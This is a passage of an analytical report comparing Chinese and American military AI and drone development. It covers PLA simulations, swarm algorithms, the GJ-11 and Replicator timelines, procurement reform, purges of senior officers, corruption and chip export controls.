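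A Rocket Force brigade uses AI in training. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) watched a drill for their *PLA Daily* article *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*. An unidentified aircraft approached a missile position at a height of 1,000 metres. The commander gave orders from the training centre, and real crews at a distant site deployed their equipment in step with the simulation. Their jamming failed, and the aircraft came within one kilometre while a vehicle's sighting system corrected its aim for wind, humidity and the target's motion. The reporters do not say whether the crew hit the aircraft.

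Before the upgrade, soldiers had complained that simulated fights felt like a computer game. The software now simulates an enemy that tries to outwit them and records which team reacted slowly, which instructors used to judge partly by impression. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, warns that relying on AI to make up for missing combat experience brings its own risks. The *PLA Daily* article is a feature praising the brigade, so it is reasonable evidence that the system exists but poor evidence that it makes soldiers better. According to the South China Morning Post, another PLA experiment gave an AI "virtual commander" supreme authority, but only in computer war games in a laboratory.

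### How a swarm flies without pilots

Two hundred drones would need 200 pilots if each were steered by hand. Designers avoid this by giving every drone the same few rules to apply to its nearest neighbours, which hold the flock together without anyone directing it. A classic set is to keep a minimum distance, match the neighbours' speed and direction, and drift towards the middle of the group.

Local rules also reduce radio traffic. A swarm of 200 drones would need 39,800 links if each drone sent its position separately to every other, but only 1,200 if each followed its six nearest neighbours.

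The drones can divide work by holding an auction. Suppose two buildings need searching and three drones are nearby. Each drone broadcasts how long it would take to reach each building. The quickest available drone takes each building, and the third waits in reserve. If one crashes, the remaining drones repeat the auction.

In *基于大语言模型的集群协同决策研究*, Zou, Ding and colleagues tried using a language model to make such choices. Two of them work at the state aviation conglomerate's aircraft design institute in Chengdu. Their program gave models including GPT and DeepSeek a written description of the situation, then turned the answers into tasks and positions for the drones. They compared the method with optimisation and machine-learning programs and called it feasible, but ran it only in simulation.

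All these methods require each drone to have the others' positions, which today arrive mostly by radio. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told The Wall Street Journal that drones cannot yet sense their surroundings well enough to keep track of one another. If jamming blocks the radio messages for two seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. If it has also turned, it may be tens of metres from its predicted position, which is enough to cause a collision in a tight formation.

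Jamming also cuts the link to the operator. A drone that loses its pilot can land, fly home or continue on its own, but only continuing is useful to an attacker. Designers therefore want cameras and onboard software that let a drone follow its neighbours, avoid obstacles and recognise a target without any signal. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told the newspaper that the war in Ukraine had reinforced the PLA's interest in drones that carry out orders on their own. Steering a drone through a long optical fibre also avoids jamming, but the fibres would tangle in a swarm.

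Bradley sees two obstacles to the autonomous solution. Engineers struggle to find enough data to train reliable models, and they have difficulty combining machine-learning models with the hand-written programs that control the rest of the aircraft.

### Hawks, doves and a television test

Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing modelled drone defence on birds of prey. They trained defending drones to pick out the most vulnerable attacker, as a hawk does with its prey, and gave the attackers evasive behaviour based on doves. In a simulated fight of five against five, the defending drones destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

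The simulation's drones moved more like real aircraft than those in other animal-inspired models, according to The Wall Street Journal. Bradley considered the simulation a relatively minor advance that was unlikely to attract much attention in the United States, but he took it as a sign that Chinese researchers are thinking seriously about algorithms that could win a specific tactical contest.

Much of the difficulty in such a fight comes before the 5.3 seconds begin. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers about 160 metres in that time, so the two sides must have started close together unless the simulated aircraft were much faster. Real defenders would first have to find the attackers, but a simulator already holds every aircraft's position, so the perception problem Bradley describes disappears unless the programmers hide or blur that information. The doves also dodged as their designers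 had taught them to, while a real enemy might send 50 cheap decoys, jam the hawks or attack from behind a hill. One result with equal numbers is a poor guide to how the hawks would do in those cases.

The PLA has flown much larger groups. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 NUDT drones. The drones were doing reconnaissance, so the soldier did not have to decide whether to attack, which is the hardest part of the operator's job. Viewers cannot tell how often the soldier had to intervene or how many attempts came before the one broadcast.

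The number of drones flown together is not a good measure of their capability. In 2015 one pilot controlled 50 drones at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. A Chinese state company broke that record the following year, and the record changed hands again in 2017. Drones then could fly together at a set distance but do little else. Light shows use hundreds of drones, but the drones follow a script.

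In 2024, state television showed footage of Swarm 1, a truck that can release up to 48 small fixed-wing drones. Five or more trucks could together launch as many as 200, and the broadcaster claimed that the drones could split up for reconnaissance, strikes and deception. A truck gets many drones into the air quickly, but their range limits how far from it they can fight. The Jiutian, a large drone that carries smaller drones and releases them in the air, may get around this limit. According to state media, it first flew in December 2025, but that flight did not show a swarm leaving it and working together. An aircraft of that size would also be an obvious target for air defences.

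Chinese institutions also hold far more patents on swarming than American ones, usually put at about 930 to about 60. The gap reflects real interest, since hundreds of the Chinese patents belong to defence companies and universities with military ties, but it is a poor measure of which country has the better swarms. The hawk-and-dove simulation earned a patent without any drones being flown, and many other patents adjust algorithms modelled on ants, sheep, coyotes or whales for a theoretical gain. American companies may prefer to keep their methods secret, and the US government can order inventors not to publish military ideas.

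Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, and pointed out to Military Times that the PLA already has drone carriers in service. China's advantage in manufacturing is easier to establish. Its factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones a year, while the United States makes tens of thousands at much higher prices. With that supply, the PLA could lose many drones and keep fighting, even if its software were no better than anyone else's.

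### Wolves, submarines and pilotless jets

The PLA's "robot wolves" are heavier, armed versions of the four-legged robot dogs that companies sell for inspection work. They appeared at the September 2025 parade. Their maker, the state-owned China South Industries Group, told state media that it was working on linking packs of them with drone swarms, so that the drones might find a target for the robots to attack.

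A walking robot can climb stairs and rubble that stop a wheeled vehicle, but its software must judge footing, choose a route and tell soldiers from civilians at the same time. Robots in a parade don't have to do any of this. Bresnick suspects that someone off screen is steering the robot dogs in Chinese videos, and the same may be true of the robot wolves.

Uncrewed submarines need autonomy more than any other vehicle here. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator cannot steer a submerged boat from far away, and sound signals are slow and may give away its position. Satellite navigation does not work under water either, so the boat has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows until the boat surfaces or recognises the seabed. Bresnick counts uncrewed underwater vehicles among the PLA's priorities for autonomy. The 2025 parade included very large ones,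 shaped like torpedoes. Their size suggests long voyages, perhaps to lay mines or watch a strait, but there is no reliable public evidence outside China of how well they navigate or what they are allowed to do without orders.

The PLA already flies drones such as the TB-001, which people control from the ground. Its more ambitious project is an uncrewed jet that accompanies a piloted fighter, scouting ahead or carrying extra weapons. The best-known Chinese example is the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing that the PLA first paraded in 2019. In November 2025 the air force released footage of one flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D, an electronic warfare aircraft.

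Formation flight is a real step, because the aircraft must hold their positions safely at speed, but they could do this under heavy remote control or on a planned route. A combat trial would have to show what the GJ-11 does when the fighter's pilot is busy, the data link fails and an unexpected radar appears. Engineers have used small drones to stage dogfights between an AI pilot and a human one, but a dogfight is a much narrower task.

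Testing for such situations is difficult even with full access to the aircraft. Jin and Bao (2026) argue in *基于大模型的智能系统试验数据分析技术初探* that traditional methods are poorly suited to the volume and variety of data from trials of intelligent military systems. They propose using large language models to help analyse the results, along with methods for separating causes from coincidences. The proposal is preliminary, and it would leave the PLA relying on one kind of AI to evaluate another.

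## Does central direction make development faster?

Central direction appears to help China start many military AI projects quickly and keep large ones going for years. There is much less evidence that it gets finished systems to troops faster than US weapons procurement does.

For the software described earlier that spots vehicles in drone video, a brigade's officers can write and publish a request in a few weeks, and a contractor might have a prototype running six months later. Fielding it on the drones of many brigades, with training, repairs and secure data links, could take years. Learning from use comes after that, as crews report errors, such as haystacks mistaken for lorries, and get a better version back.

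An instruction from Beijing should speed up requests most, because an officer can comply by publishing a request. Beijing can also pay for prototypes. Fielding systems requires factories, steady budgets and trained crews, which planners can influence but cannot create at short notice. Learning what works requires crews who will tell their superiors that a favoured project doesn't work, and a strict chain of command may make that harder.

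### Three to six months to deliver

Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read set deadlines of three to six months, while key PLA projects get three years. The researchers think the PLA was running cheap trials and expected little of any single one. In a *Foreign Affairs* article about the requests, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they argue that rapid experiments will speed up learning even if individual systems fail.

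For software, funding many small projects is probably better than funding one large one. The average price in the award notices is about $256,000, so the PLA could pay for 39 small projects with $10 million. If one in ten worked, it would have about four useful tools, while a single $10 million project might have produced one better tool or nothing. But the PLA loses much of the benefit if nobody records why the other 35 failed.

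A short deadline is also weaker evidence of speed than it looks. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether contractors met the deadlines or how well their products performed. Some contractors may only have been adapting software they already sold. A unit might also set a short deadline because it had to spend its budget before the end of the year.

Many of the requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, so a company founded in mid-2023, during the rush into generative AI that followed ChatGPT, could not have bid for those contracts until mid-2026. The rule may protect the PLA from shell companies, but it excludes some of the firms most likely to have new ideas. It has exceptions. Probasco and colleagues point out that PLA units asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023, but this is a weak example because an older contractor can download and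 install them.

Western militaries have set up offices, including the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and NATO's DIANA accelerator, to find such start-ups. Terrill (2026), in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry*, reports that experts see the Pentagon's recent drone contests as part of a broader shift in how it buys technology and cultivates new firms.

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 Chinese AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this an increase of 16 per cent, but their counts give 20 per cent. (They may have divided by the 2024 figure, which gives about 17 per cent.) The value of the notices rose more slowly, by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

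This growth outpaced the defence budget, which was rising by about 7 per cent a year. It shows that the PLA was buying more AI, but not that any project moved faster. Some of the increase may also come from officers using fashionable AI terms in project titles, since they had good reason to do so and the researchers searched for those terms.

### The GJ-11, from 2013 to 2026

The GJ-11 stealth drone is one of the few Chinese uncrewed aircraft that outsiders can follow from prototype to reported service. Its prototype first flew in 2013, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*. Engineers then redesigned it to be harder for radar to detect, and the PLA paraded a mock-up of the new version in October 2019. Satellite images showed two GJ-11s at the Malan test base in Xinjiang in July 2024, and three at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet near the Indian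 border, from 6 August to 5 September 2025.

In November 2025 the air force released a film of a GJ-11 flying with two crewed jets. Some observers took this as proof that the drone was in service. TWZ thought the film alone was not enough, although the aircraft at Shigatse suggested at least operational testing. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii*, the defence publisher Janes reported that the air force had announced the drone's entry into service that month. By that account, the GJ-11 entered service 12 years after its first flight and six years after its first parade.

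On 9 November 2026, Chinese state television repeated that the GJ-11 drone had entered service and reported that two operators had hit a target on its first live-fire strike mission, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*. One operator admitted that thick cloud had hidden the target at first, and they found it only on another pass, according to Știrile ProTV's *Noi imagini cu drona „invizibilă” a Chinei*. Chinese state television did not say when the test took place or which weapon the drone used.

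A naval version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability*.

Nobody outside China knows how many GJ-11s the air force has, so "in service" could mean three aircraft or a hundred. The programme is a poor measure of progress in AI because, according to state television, operators control the whole flight from a cabin on the ground, and in the live-fire test a person decided to release the weapon. The PLA may have spent those 12 years mostly on the airframe, the engine exhaust and the data link.

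### Replicator, from 2023 to 2026

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, cheap enough that the military could lose many of them without much concern. They were meant to offset what she called China's advantage in mass: "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

Deliveries under the Replicator programme began in May 2024, according to Janes, a little over eight months after the announcement. The Pentagon did this partly by buying existing products, such as the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles before diving on its target. After that the programme slowed. By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). T.S. Allen,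 the programme's former director, also spoke of hundreds but suggested there were "thousands more on contract", DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames several problems for the shortcomings of Replicator, the Pentagon's drone programme. Some of the chosen drones had persistent technical faults or did not work well with existing command systems, and manufacturers could not build them cheaply or quickly enough. The Pentagon also failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other programmes, which annoyed Congress.

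In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio from the DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). In October 2026 it began merging that group into another new body, Task Force Autonomous Warfare (UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). The task force is meant to help create a permanent Autonomous Warfare Command. If the task force moves into that command, the work begun under Replicator will have been run by four organizations in about four years.

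### What the two timelines show

Replicator delivered something in eight months and the GJ-11 took 12 years, but those dates are not enough to show that the American system is faster. The GJ-11 is a stealthy jet that a Chinese commentator estimates at more than ten tonnes, while most of the drones the Pentagon has named under Replicator are small. The starting points also differ, because the Pentagon announced Replicator before delivering anything, while the GJ-11's designers had been flying a prototype for six years before the aircraft's first parade.

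A better test is how each country responded when a project became difficult. China kept paying for the GJ-11 through a major redesign. The United States had a comparable aircraft, the X-47B, which the Navy landed on a carrier in July 2013, the year the Chinese prototype first flew. The Navy then dropped the idea of a stealthy strike drone and chose to develop an uncrewed tanker instead. TWZ finds very little public evidence of American work on drones like the GJ-11 since then, though secret programmes may exist.

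The GJ-11 supports the view that central direction helps projects persist. The sample is biased, though, because China does not show failed drones at its military parades. It may have abandoned several aircraft for each GJ-11, and persistence is only useful when the project is worth continuing.

### The case for central direction

People who say the Chinese system is faster usually point first to its stable priorities. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 both called for faster development of intelligent weapons, so a state aircraft company could hire engineers in 2021 and expect the work to last. This stability does speed development, but its effect is easy to exaggerate because the leadership keeps the same general goal while changing the organisations responsible for it, as Xi did when he dissolved the Strategic Support Force.

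Predictable funding is a stronger argument for central direction. China's legislature does not block the defence budget. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in the 2027 budget, after $225.9 million the year before, but only about $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a separate procedure for passing budget bills. In mid-October, two weeks into the financial year, Congress had approved neither, according to UA.News. An American drone company therefore could not know whether DAWG would have about $1 billion or $54.6 billion to spend. A Chinese supplier to a priority programme is unlikely to face such uncertainty.

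But even the smaller American sum is nearly four times the yearly value of the priced contracts in the Georgetown data, which leave out secret purchases. A programme that waits months for $1 billion may still end up with more money than a programme that gets a smaller amount on time.

China's clearest advantage is its output of a million or more small drones a year. A representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese state arms company, claimed that the government had ordered almost a million light attack drones for delivery by 2026 (Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*), but no other source has confirmed the order. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that American-made military quadcopters can cost more than $15,000, at least three times the price of a similar Chinese one (carried by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN).

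Central planners deserve only some of the credit for China's strength in drones. China has about 80 per cent of the American commercial drone market by sales, and the Journal attributes nearly all of that share to one company, DJI, whose customers include film-makers, estate agents and factory inspectors. State support for batteries and electric motors probably helped, and American manufacturers struggle most with those parts. Nobody planned DJI as a weapons supplier, but a government that wants attack drones can use such an industry once it exists.

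The figure of a million also applies only to small drones. Zhongwu UAV, which makes the Wing Loong series of combat drones, can build 200 medium and large ones a year, according to ThePrint. Shortages of parts such as sensors and flight controllers would also limit wartime output, even if planners converted civilian factories, according to a Beijing Institute of Technology simulation (TecnoAndroid's *Droni militari, la Cina rischia di non reggere la produzione*).

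Ukraine's experience suggests that urgency can matter more than long-term planning. It was producing about 3,000 drones in February 2022, almost all of them imported whole from China, according to Cat Buchatskiy in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Last year it built around 4 million drones and robotic systems, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank. This growth happened without a five-year plan. Ukraine still depends heavily on Chinese parts, so its experience also shows that an industry can gain a lot from China's factories without sharing China's political system.

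### The case for competition

Critics of the central-direction argument say that private firms competing for business produce the advances and officials claim the credit. The award notices partly support this view, since private vendors won the most AI contracts.

Competition explains much less about large weapons, where the PLA still protects state companies from competitors. State conglomerates dominate military drone production, according to a June 2025 article in Defense One, with universities and private firms working alongside them. Analysts link the GJ-11 stealth drone to Hongdu, a subsidiary of the state aviation conglomerate. So state direction may explain the GJ-11, while competition may explain the software that a brigade buys for $200,000.

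The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is a public experiment in competition. The department plans to spend $1.1 billion over two years and hold a new contest about every six months, according to its announcement in Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Military operators fly the companies' attack drones, the department publishes a ranking, and the best performers get orders. The department hopes to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000 and to field more than 200,000 by 2027.

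The designs improved quickly. In the first contest, early in 2026, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models in the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometres (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Some of this gain came from selection, because a qualifying round had cut the field from 49 companies to 19 and the weakest drones never reached the second contest. But a company that failed in March could see how far behind it was, and had a few months to catch up before a large order.

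Deliveries were slower. The winners of the first contest were supposed to supply half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes the delay to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, since US law bars the military from using Chinese ones. RUSI counted fewer than 3,000 deliveries by the middle of the year, so most of the 13,440 drones arrived over the summer.

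The contest shows that competition can improve a design in months, but competition cannot build a motor industry that quickly, and the American government had to organise and pay for the contest. Chinese officials do something similar on a smaller scale when they advertise a software contract. Both governments direct spending and rely on competing firms, so the useful comparison is how much each does so and for which products.

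### How far to believe the success stories

Chinese officials who want promotion have strong reasons to exaggerate progress. Exaggeration would distort the public record most at the fielding stage, because outsiders can count tenders and photograph aircraft but cannot see whether a brigade uses its new software. It would also slow the PLA, because headquarters may order more of a poor tool if a battalion reports that it works well.

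American officials were optimistic too. In May 2024 Hicks said that Replicator was "delivering capabilities at greater speed and scale", but 15 months later it missed its target by a wide margin. Outsiders could find this out because Congress asked questions, its research service published a critical summary, and Roblin counted the late drones on the Pentagon's own order-tracking website. China has no equivalent of that website. American programmes look slower than Chinese ones partly because the public sees their failures.

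Some Chinese reports describe problems as well as successes. The GJ-11 broadcast included the operator's account of nearly missing the target, and PLA officers regularly criticise their own force in the military press. But the broadcast presented this as a problem the crew had overcome, and none of these accounts gives a failure rate.

The United States has a clearer lead in learning from use, because its forces have fought recently and the PLA has not. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Military Times that AI had played a key role in identifying targets and planning American and Israeli strikes in the war with Iran. He expected the PLA to learn from this, but it can only study the results from outside, while American officers know which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, also sees a problem in the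 PLA's deeply centralised command culture, because using AI effectively requires junior commanders to make their own decisions. Central control can keep a programme funded for 12 years, but it could also discourage a captain from changing how his unit uses AI.

### American buying reform

The Georgetown researchers say that American military procurement has long moved at a "glacial pace". Congress included reforms in its defence act for 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach" to officials who block change.

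The largest changes so far concern drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams (2026), *Under new management*). On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. The manager's office will also try a new purchasing process that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together for rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Most of the money and contracts would stay with the services.

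Much of this is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Officials are to consult Congress about its buying powers by the end of December 2026 and choose a commander by 7 January. The president can create a command himself, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a rival version with its own budget line and narrower buying powers. If Congress does nothing, the memo suggests that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers.

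The United States is therefore concentrating authority over drones in one headquarters, while the PLA is trying to attract more small private suppliers. Each country is borrowing from the other's method, and the Georgetown researchers describe a cycle in which the two push each other forward.

### Who is judged ahead

Analysts give different answers depending on the technology:

| Area | Judged ahead | Basis |
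|---|---|---|
| Military AI overall | United States | Modern War Institute at West Point, March 2026, which calls the lead "commanding" (Military Times) |
| Computing power, technical talent, operational experience | United States | The Georgetown researchers (The Decoder) |
| Cheap small drones in large numbers | China | Factory output and prices |
| Drone swarms | Possibly China | Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University, citing drone carriers in service |
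| Stealthy flying-wing combat drones | China, on public evidence | TWZ |

The West Point judgement rests partly on a count of data centres, with more than 4,000 in the United States and about 400 in China. This measure is crude, because most data centres serve civilians and their sizes vary enormously. Yi's evidence is better. She says Chinese academics openly accept in their writing that China cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI, and they have little reason to understate their country's strength.

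The Georgetown researchers warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. They were concerned that Washington had classified Anthropic, a leading American developer, as a supply chain risk, which largely cut it off from government work.

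## What slows the programme down?

Purges of senior officers, corruption in arms buying, American limits on advanced chips, a shortage of combat data and the Party's insistence on political control all slow the PLA's AI projects. They affect projects at different stages. A shortage of chips makes it hard to train a large model, for example, while a vacant command post can leave nobody to approve wider use of a working tool. Outsiders cannot measure the delay because the PLA does not publish its project schedules.

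### A commission of two

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. Zhang was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and the most senior officer under Xi. Liu headed the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Of the six people Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained. Lim describes him as a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

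The Party leadership expelled generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists charges including disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes in return for promotions, but does not mention any weapons project. Some analysts think the two generals had clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation, although Lim considers the reasons uncertain. Reuters' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* notes that Zhang was one of the few leading officers with combat experience.

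Lim argued in August that Xi could fill the commission's vacancies at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and that he seemed willing to tolerate them. The Committee met in October and did not fill them, so Zhang Shengmin was still the only member besides Xi, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

The gaps extend well below the commission. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. They listed another 65 as missing or potentially purged because they had missed meetings they were expected to attend. The second number is less certain, since one theatre commander on such a list later reappeared. In February 2026 only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder. Acting officers filled 23, 12 appeared empty,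 and the researchers had no information on the other six.

Xi has begun to fill some of the posts. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* reports that nine officers wore the insignia of the theatre commands at the October meeting, though Beijing has not announced their appointments or made clear whether they are permanent.

Vacancies probably matter most when a small project has to grow. A brigade can decide on its own to test software that spots vehicles in drone video, but putting that software on every drone in a theatre requires someone to move money, change how units report targets and take the blame if it fails. An acting commander who may lose the post within months has good reason to leave that decision to a successor. Lin and colleagues think it is unclear whether interim leaders have the authority or experience to make larger changes.

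The purges may also have reduced the chances to test software that combines, say, a navy radar with an army drone, because such tests need exercises that bring the services together. In 2024 the PLA twice launched a large exercise around Taiwan within four days of an event that angered Beijing. In 2025 its response took 19 days in April and 12 in December. Its exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the complex ones involving several services disappeared. Lin and colleagues link these changes to the loss of planners in the Joint Staff Department and the Eastern Theatre Command, but acknowledge that the number of exercises varies from year to year. The December exercise ran more normally after the theatre got a new commander, so the PLA may be able to repair this kind of damage quickly.

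The PLA has kept up its everyday operations during the purges, and was more active overall around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea in 2025 than in 2024. The forces closest to AI have lost fewer leaders than the Rocket Force or the army. In February the Cyberspace Force's leadership was intact and the Information Support Force still had its commander, although its political commissar had probably been purged. Andrew Erickson (2026), a scholar of the Chinese military, summarises the Pentagon's view that the purges have hurt readiness but may eventually produce a more disciplined and capable force. Much of the Pentagon's information dates from before early 2025, so its assessment could not take account of the purge of Zhang Youxia.

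### When officers are afraid to report failure

The purges may do more lasting harm to AI by distorting the reports that officers send upwards. A decision support system that plans supplies needs an accurate count of the lorries each brigade can use. If a brigade reports 95 of its 100 lorries ready when only 70 are, the software will assign loads to 25 lorries that cannot move. If engineers then train the next version on several years of such reports, it will also underestimate how often old lorries break down.

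Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will, out of fear, file more false reports like these, and that AI will turn them into confident recommendations. He limits the argument to systems that depend on human reporting, such as those for readiness, logistics and personnel. A model that identifies submarines in sonar recordings is much less exposed, although an officer could still exaggerate how well it performed in a trial. The systems most at risk are therefore the ones the leadership seems to want as a remedy for weak commanders.

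The authorities know that units fake results. In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found the phrase "data fabrication" six times in the *PLA Daily* in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But in roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, he found none that connected fear of the purges with bad data for military AI. Such an article may be impossible to publish because it would blame Xi's own campaign.

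Lim bases his case on how models learn and on evidence that officers already falsify records. This makes the harm likely, but he does not identify a PLA system that false reports have spoiled, and the size of the harm is unknown.

### Bribes, prices and delayed projects

Corruption in arms buying is a separate problem from the struggle at the top, though the same people appear in both. Li Shangfu, whom Xi removed as defence minister in 2023, had earlier succeeded Zhang Youxia as head of the Equipment Development Department, the PLA's main purchasing body. Liao and Arostegui write that the purges of 2023 and 2024 in that department and the Rocket Force exposed corrupt networks in research, development and procurement. All four of the Rocket Force's past commanders have been purged.

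Bribery is especially harmful in the purchase of AI software because the software is easy to misjudge. A contractor's model might recognise 95 per cent of the vehicles in the contractor's own pictures but only 60 per cent in pictures from a different region. An honest official would ask for a test on pictures from elsewhere, but a bribed one can accept the contractor's result, and the brigade may not discover the difference until it uses the software somewhere new.

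The authorities are looking for corruption in military purchasing across the PLA. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update August 28 2026* (2026) describes a notice on the military's purchasing website that asked suppliers, bid evaluators and soldiers to report corruption in Rocket Force contracts by 30 November. The website had carried the same request about the Air Force in December 2025 and about the Cyberspace Force in August 2024, when that force was four months old.

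The investigations have also reached the companies. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), a Polish report on an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), lists several disgraced executives. One was a vice-president of China Electronics Technology Group, found guilty of taking bribes and benefits worth 289 million yuan. The group won more of the AI contracts in the Georgetown award notices than any other state company, but no public evidence connects his bribes with AI. One of its subsidiaries, which presented itself as a civilian contractor, was implicated in a major leak of classified information in 2024 while handling purchases for a PLA unit.

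According to research cited by IISS, replacing so many executives delayed, suspended or cancelled projects. The companies' accounts are harder to interpret. After inflation, military revenue fell by 10 per cent between 2021 and 2025 at Norinco, which makes the precision strike system, and by 16 per cent at China South Industries Group, which makes the robot wolves. It rose by 18 per cent at the state aviation conglomerate. According to figures from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reported by the Taipei Times (2025), revenue at China's top arms companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, while revenue at American ones rose by 3.8 per cent.

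Some of the fall in revenue reflects a reform that helps the PLA. Suppliers of major weapons used to receive their costs plus a profit of 5 per cent, so a company earned 5 million yuan on a system that cost 100 million and 6 million if it let the cost rise to 120 million. New pricing rules in 2019 brought more tenders and negotiation. Several subsidiaries have since reported lower prices, so the PLA can get the same number of systems for less money. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much the purges have slowed production. The IISS analysts expect the purges to ease and the companies to recover.

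### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China, and has tightened the rules several times. A study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, quoted in Military Times, concludes that the controls limit Beijing's access to AI hardware. The effect on a military project depends on whether it has to train a large model or only run one.

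Training an AI model takes far more chips than running it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips over about two months. Nvidia had designed that type of chip to comply with the American export limits of the time, and Washington banned its sale to China in 2023. The finished model contains 671 billion numbers, which take up 671 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. It therefore fits on a single server with eight 96-gigabyte chips.

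A PLA unit that downloads a model and runs it on an office network therefore needs little hardware. The controls should be a bigger obstacle if the PLA wants to train its own large model on secret data, serve thousands of users at once or run millions of simulated battles. They matter least for the vision software on a small drone, which can run on a chip far below the performance limits, though other American rules restrict sales to the Chinese military.

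Stokes judged in 2024 that the controls could hamper China's ability to develop and operate military AI "at scale", but would need regular updates as China found ways around them. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* quotes the Pentagon's finding that Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024, two years after the controls began. The PLA benefits from that progress because it can use civilian models.

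Chinese buyers can also turn to domestic AI chips, the best known of which are Huawei's. Switching takes engineering time because developers wrote much of their software for Nvidia's chips and have to adapt and retest it. Domestic supply also depends on factories that lack extreme ultraviolet machines. The Shenzhen prototype is not expected to make working chips before 2028, so the factories will probably have to rely on older equipment for some years.

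Liao and Arostegui list Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain among the other countries that have tightened export controls, and think that Chinese workarounds will bring diminishing returns. China might still succeed in replacing foreign parts, but it would have to duplicate work that other countries have already done.

### Little combat data

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) is the best-known account of how Chinese specialists see their own difficulties. Bresnick, a Georgetown researcher, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. The account is now dated, because nearly all the articles predate both the American chip controls and ChatGPT.

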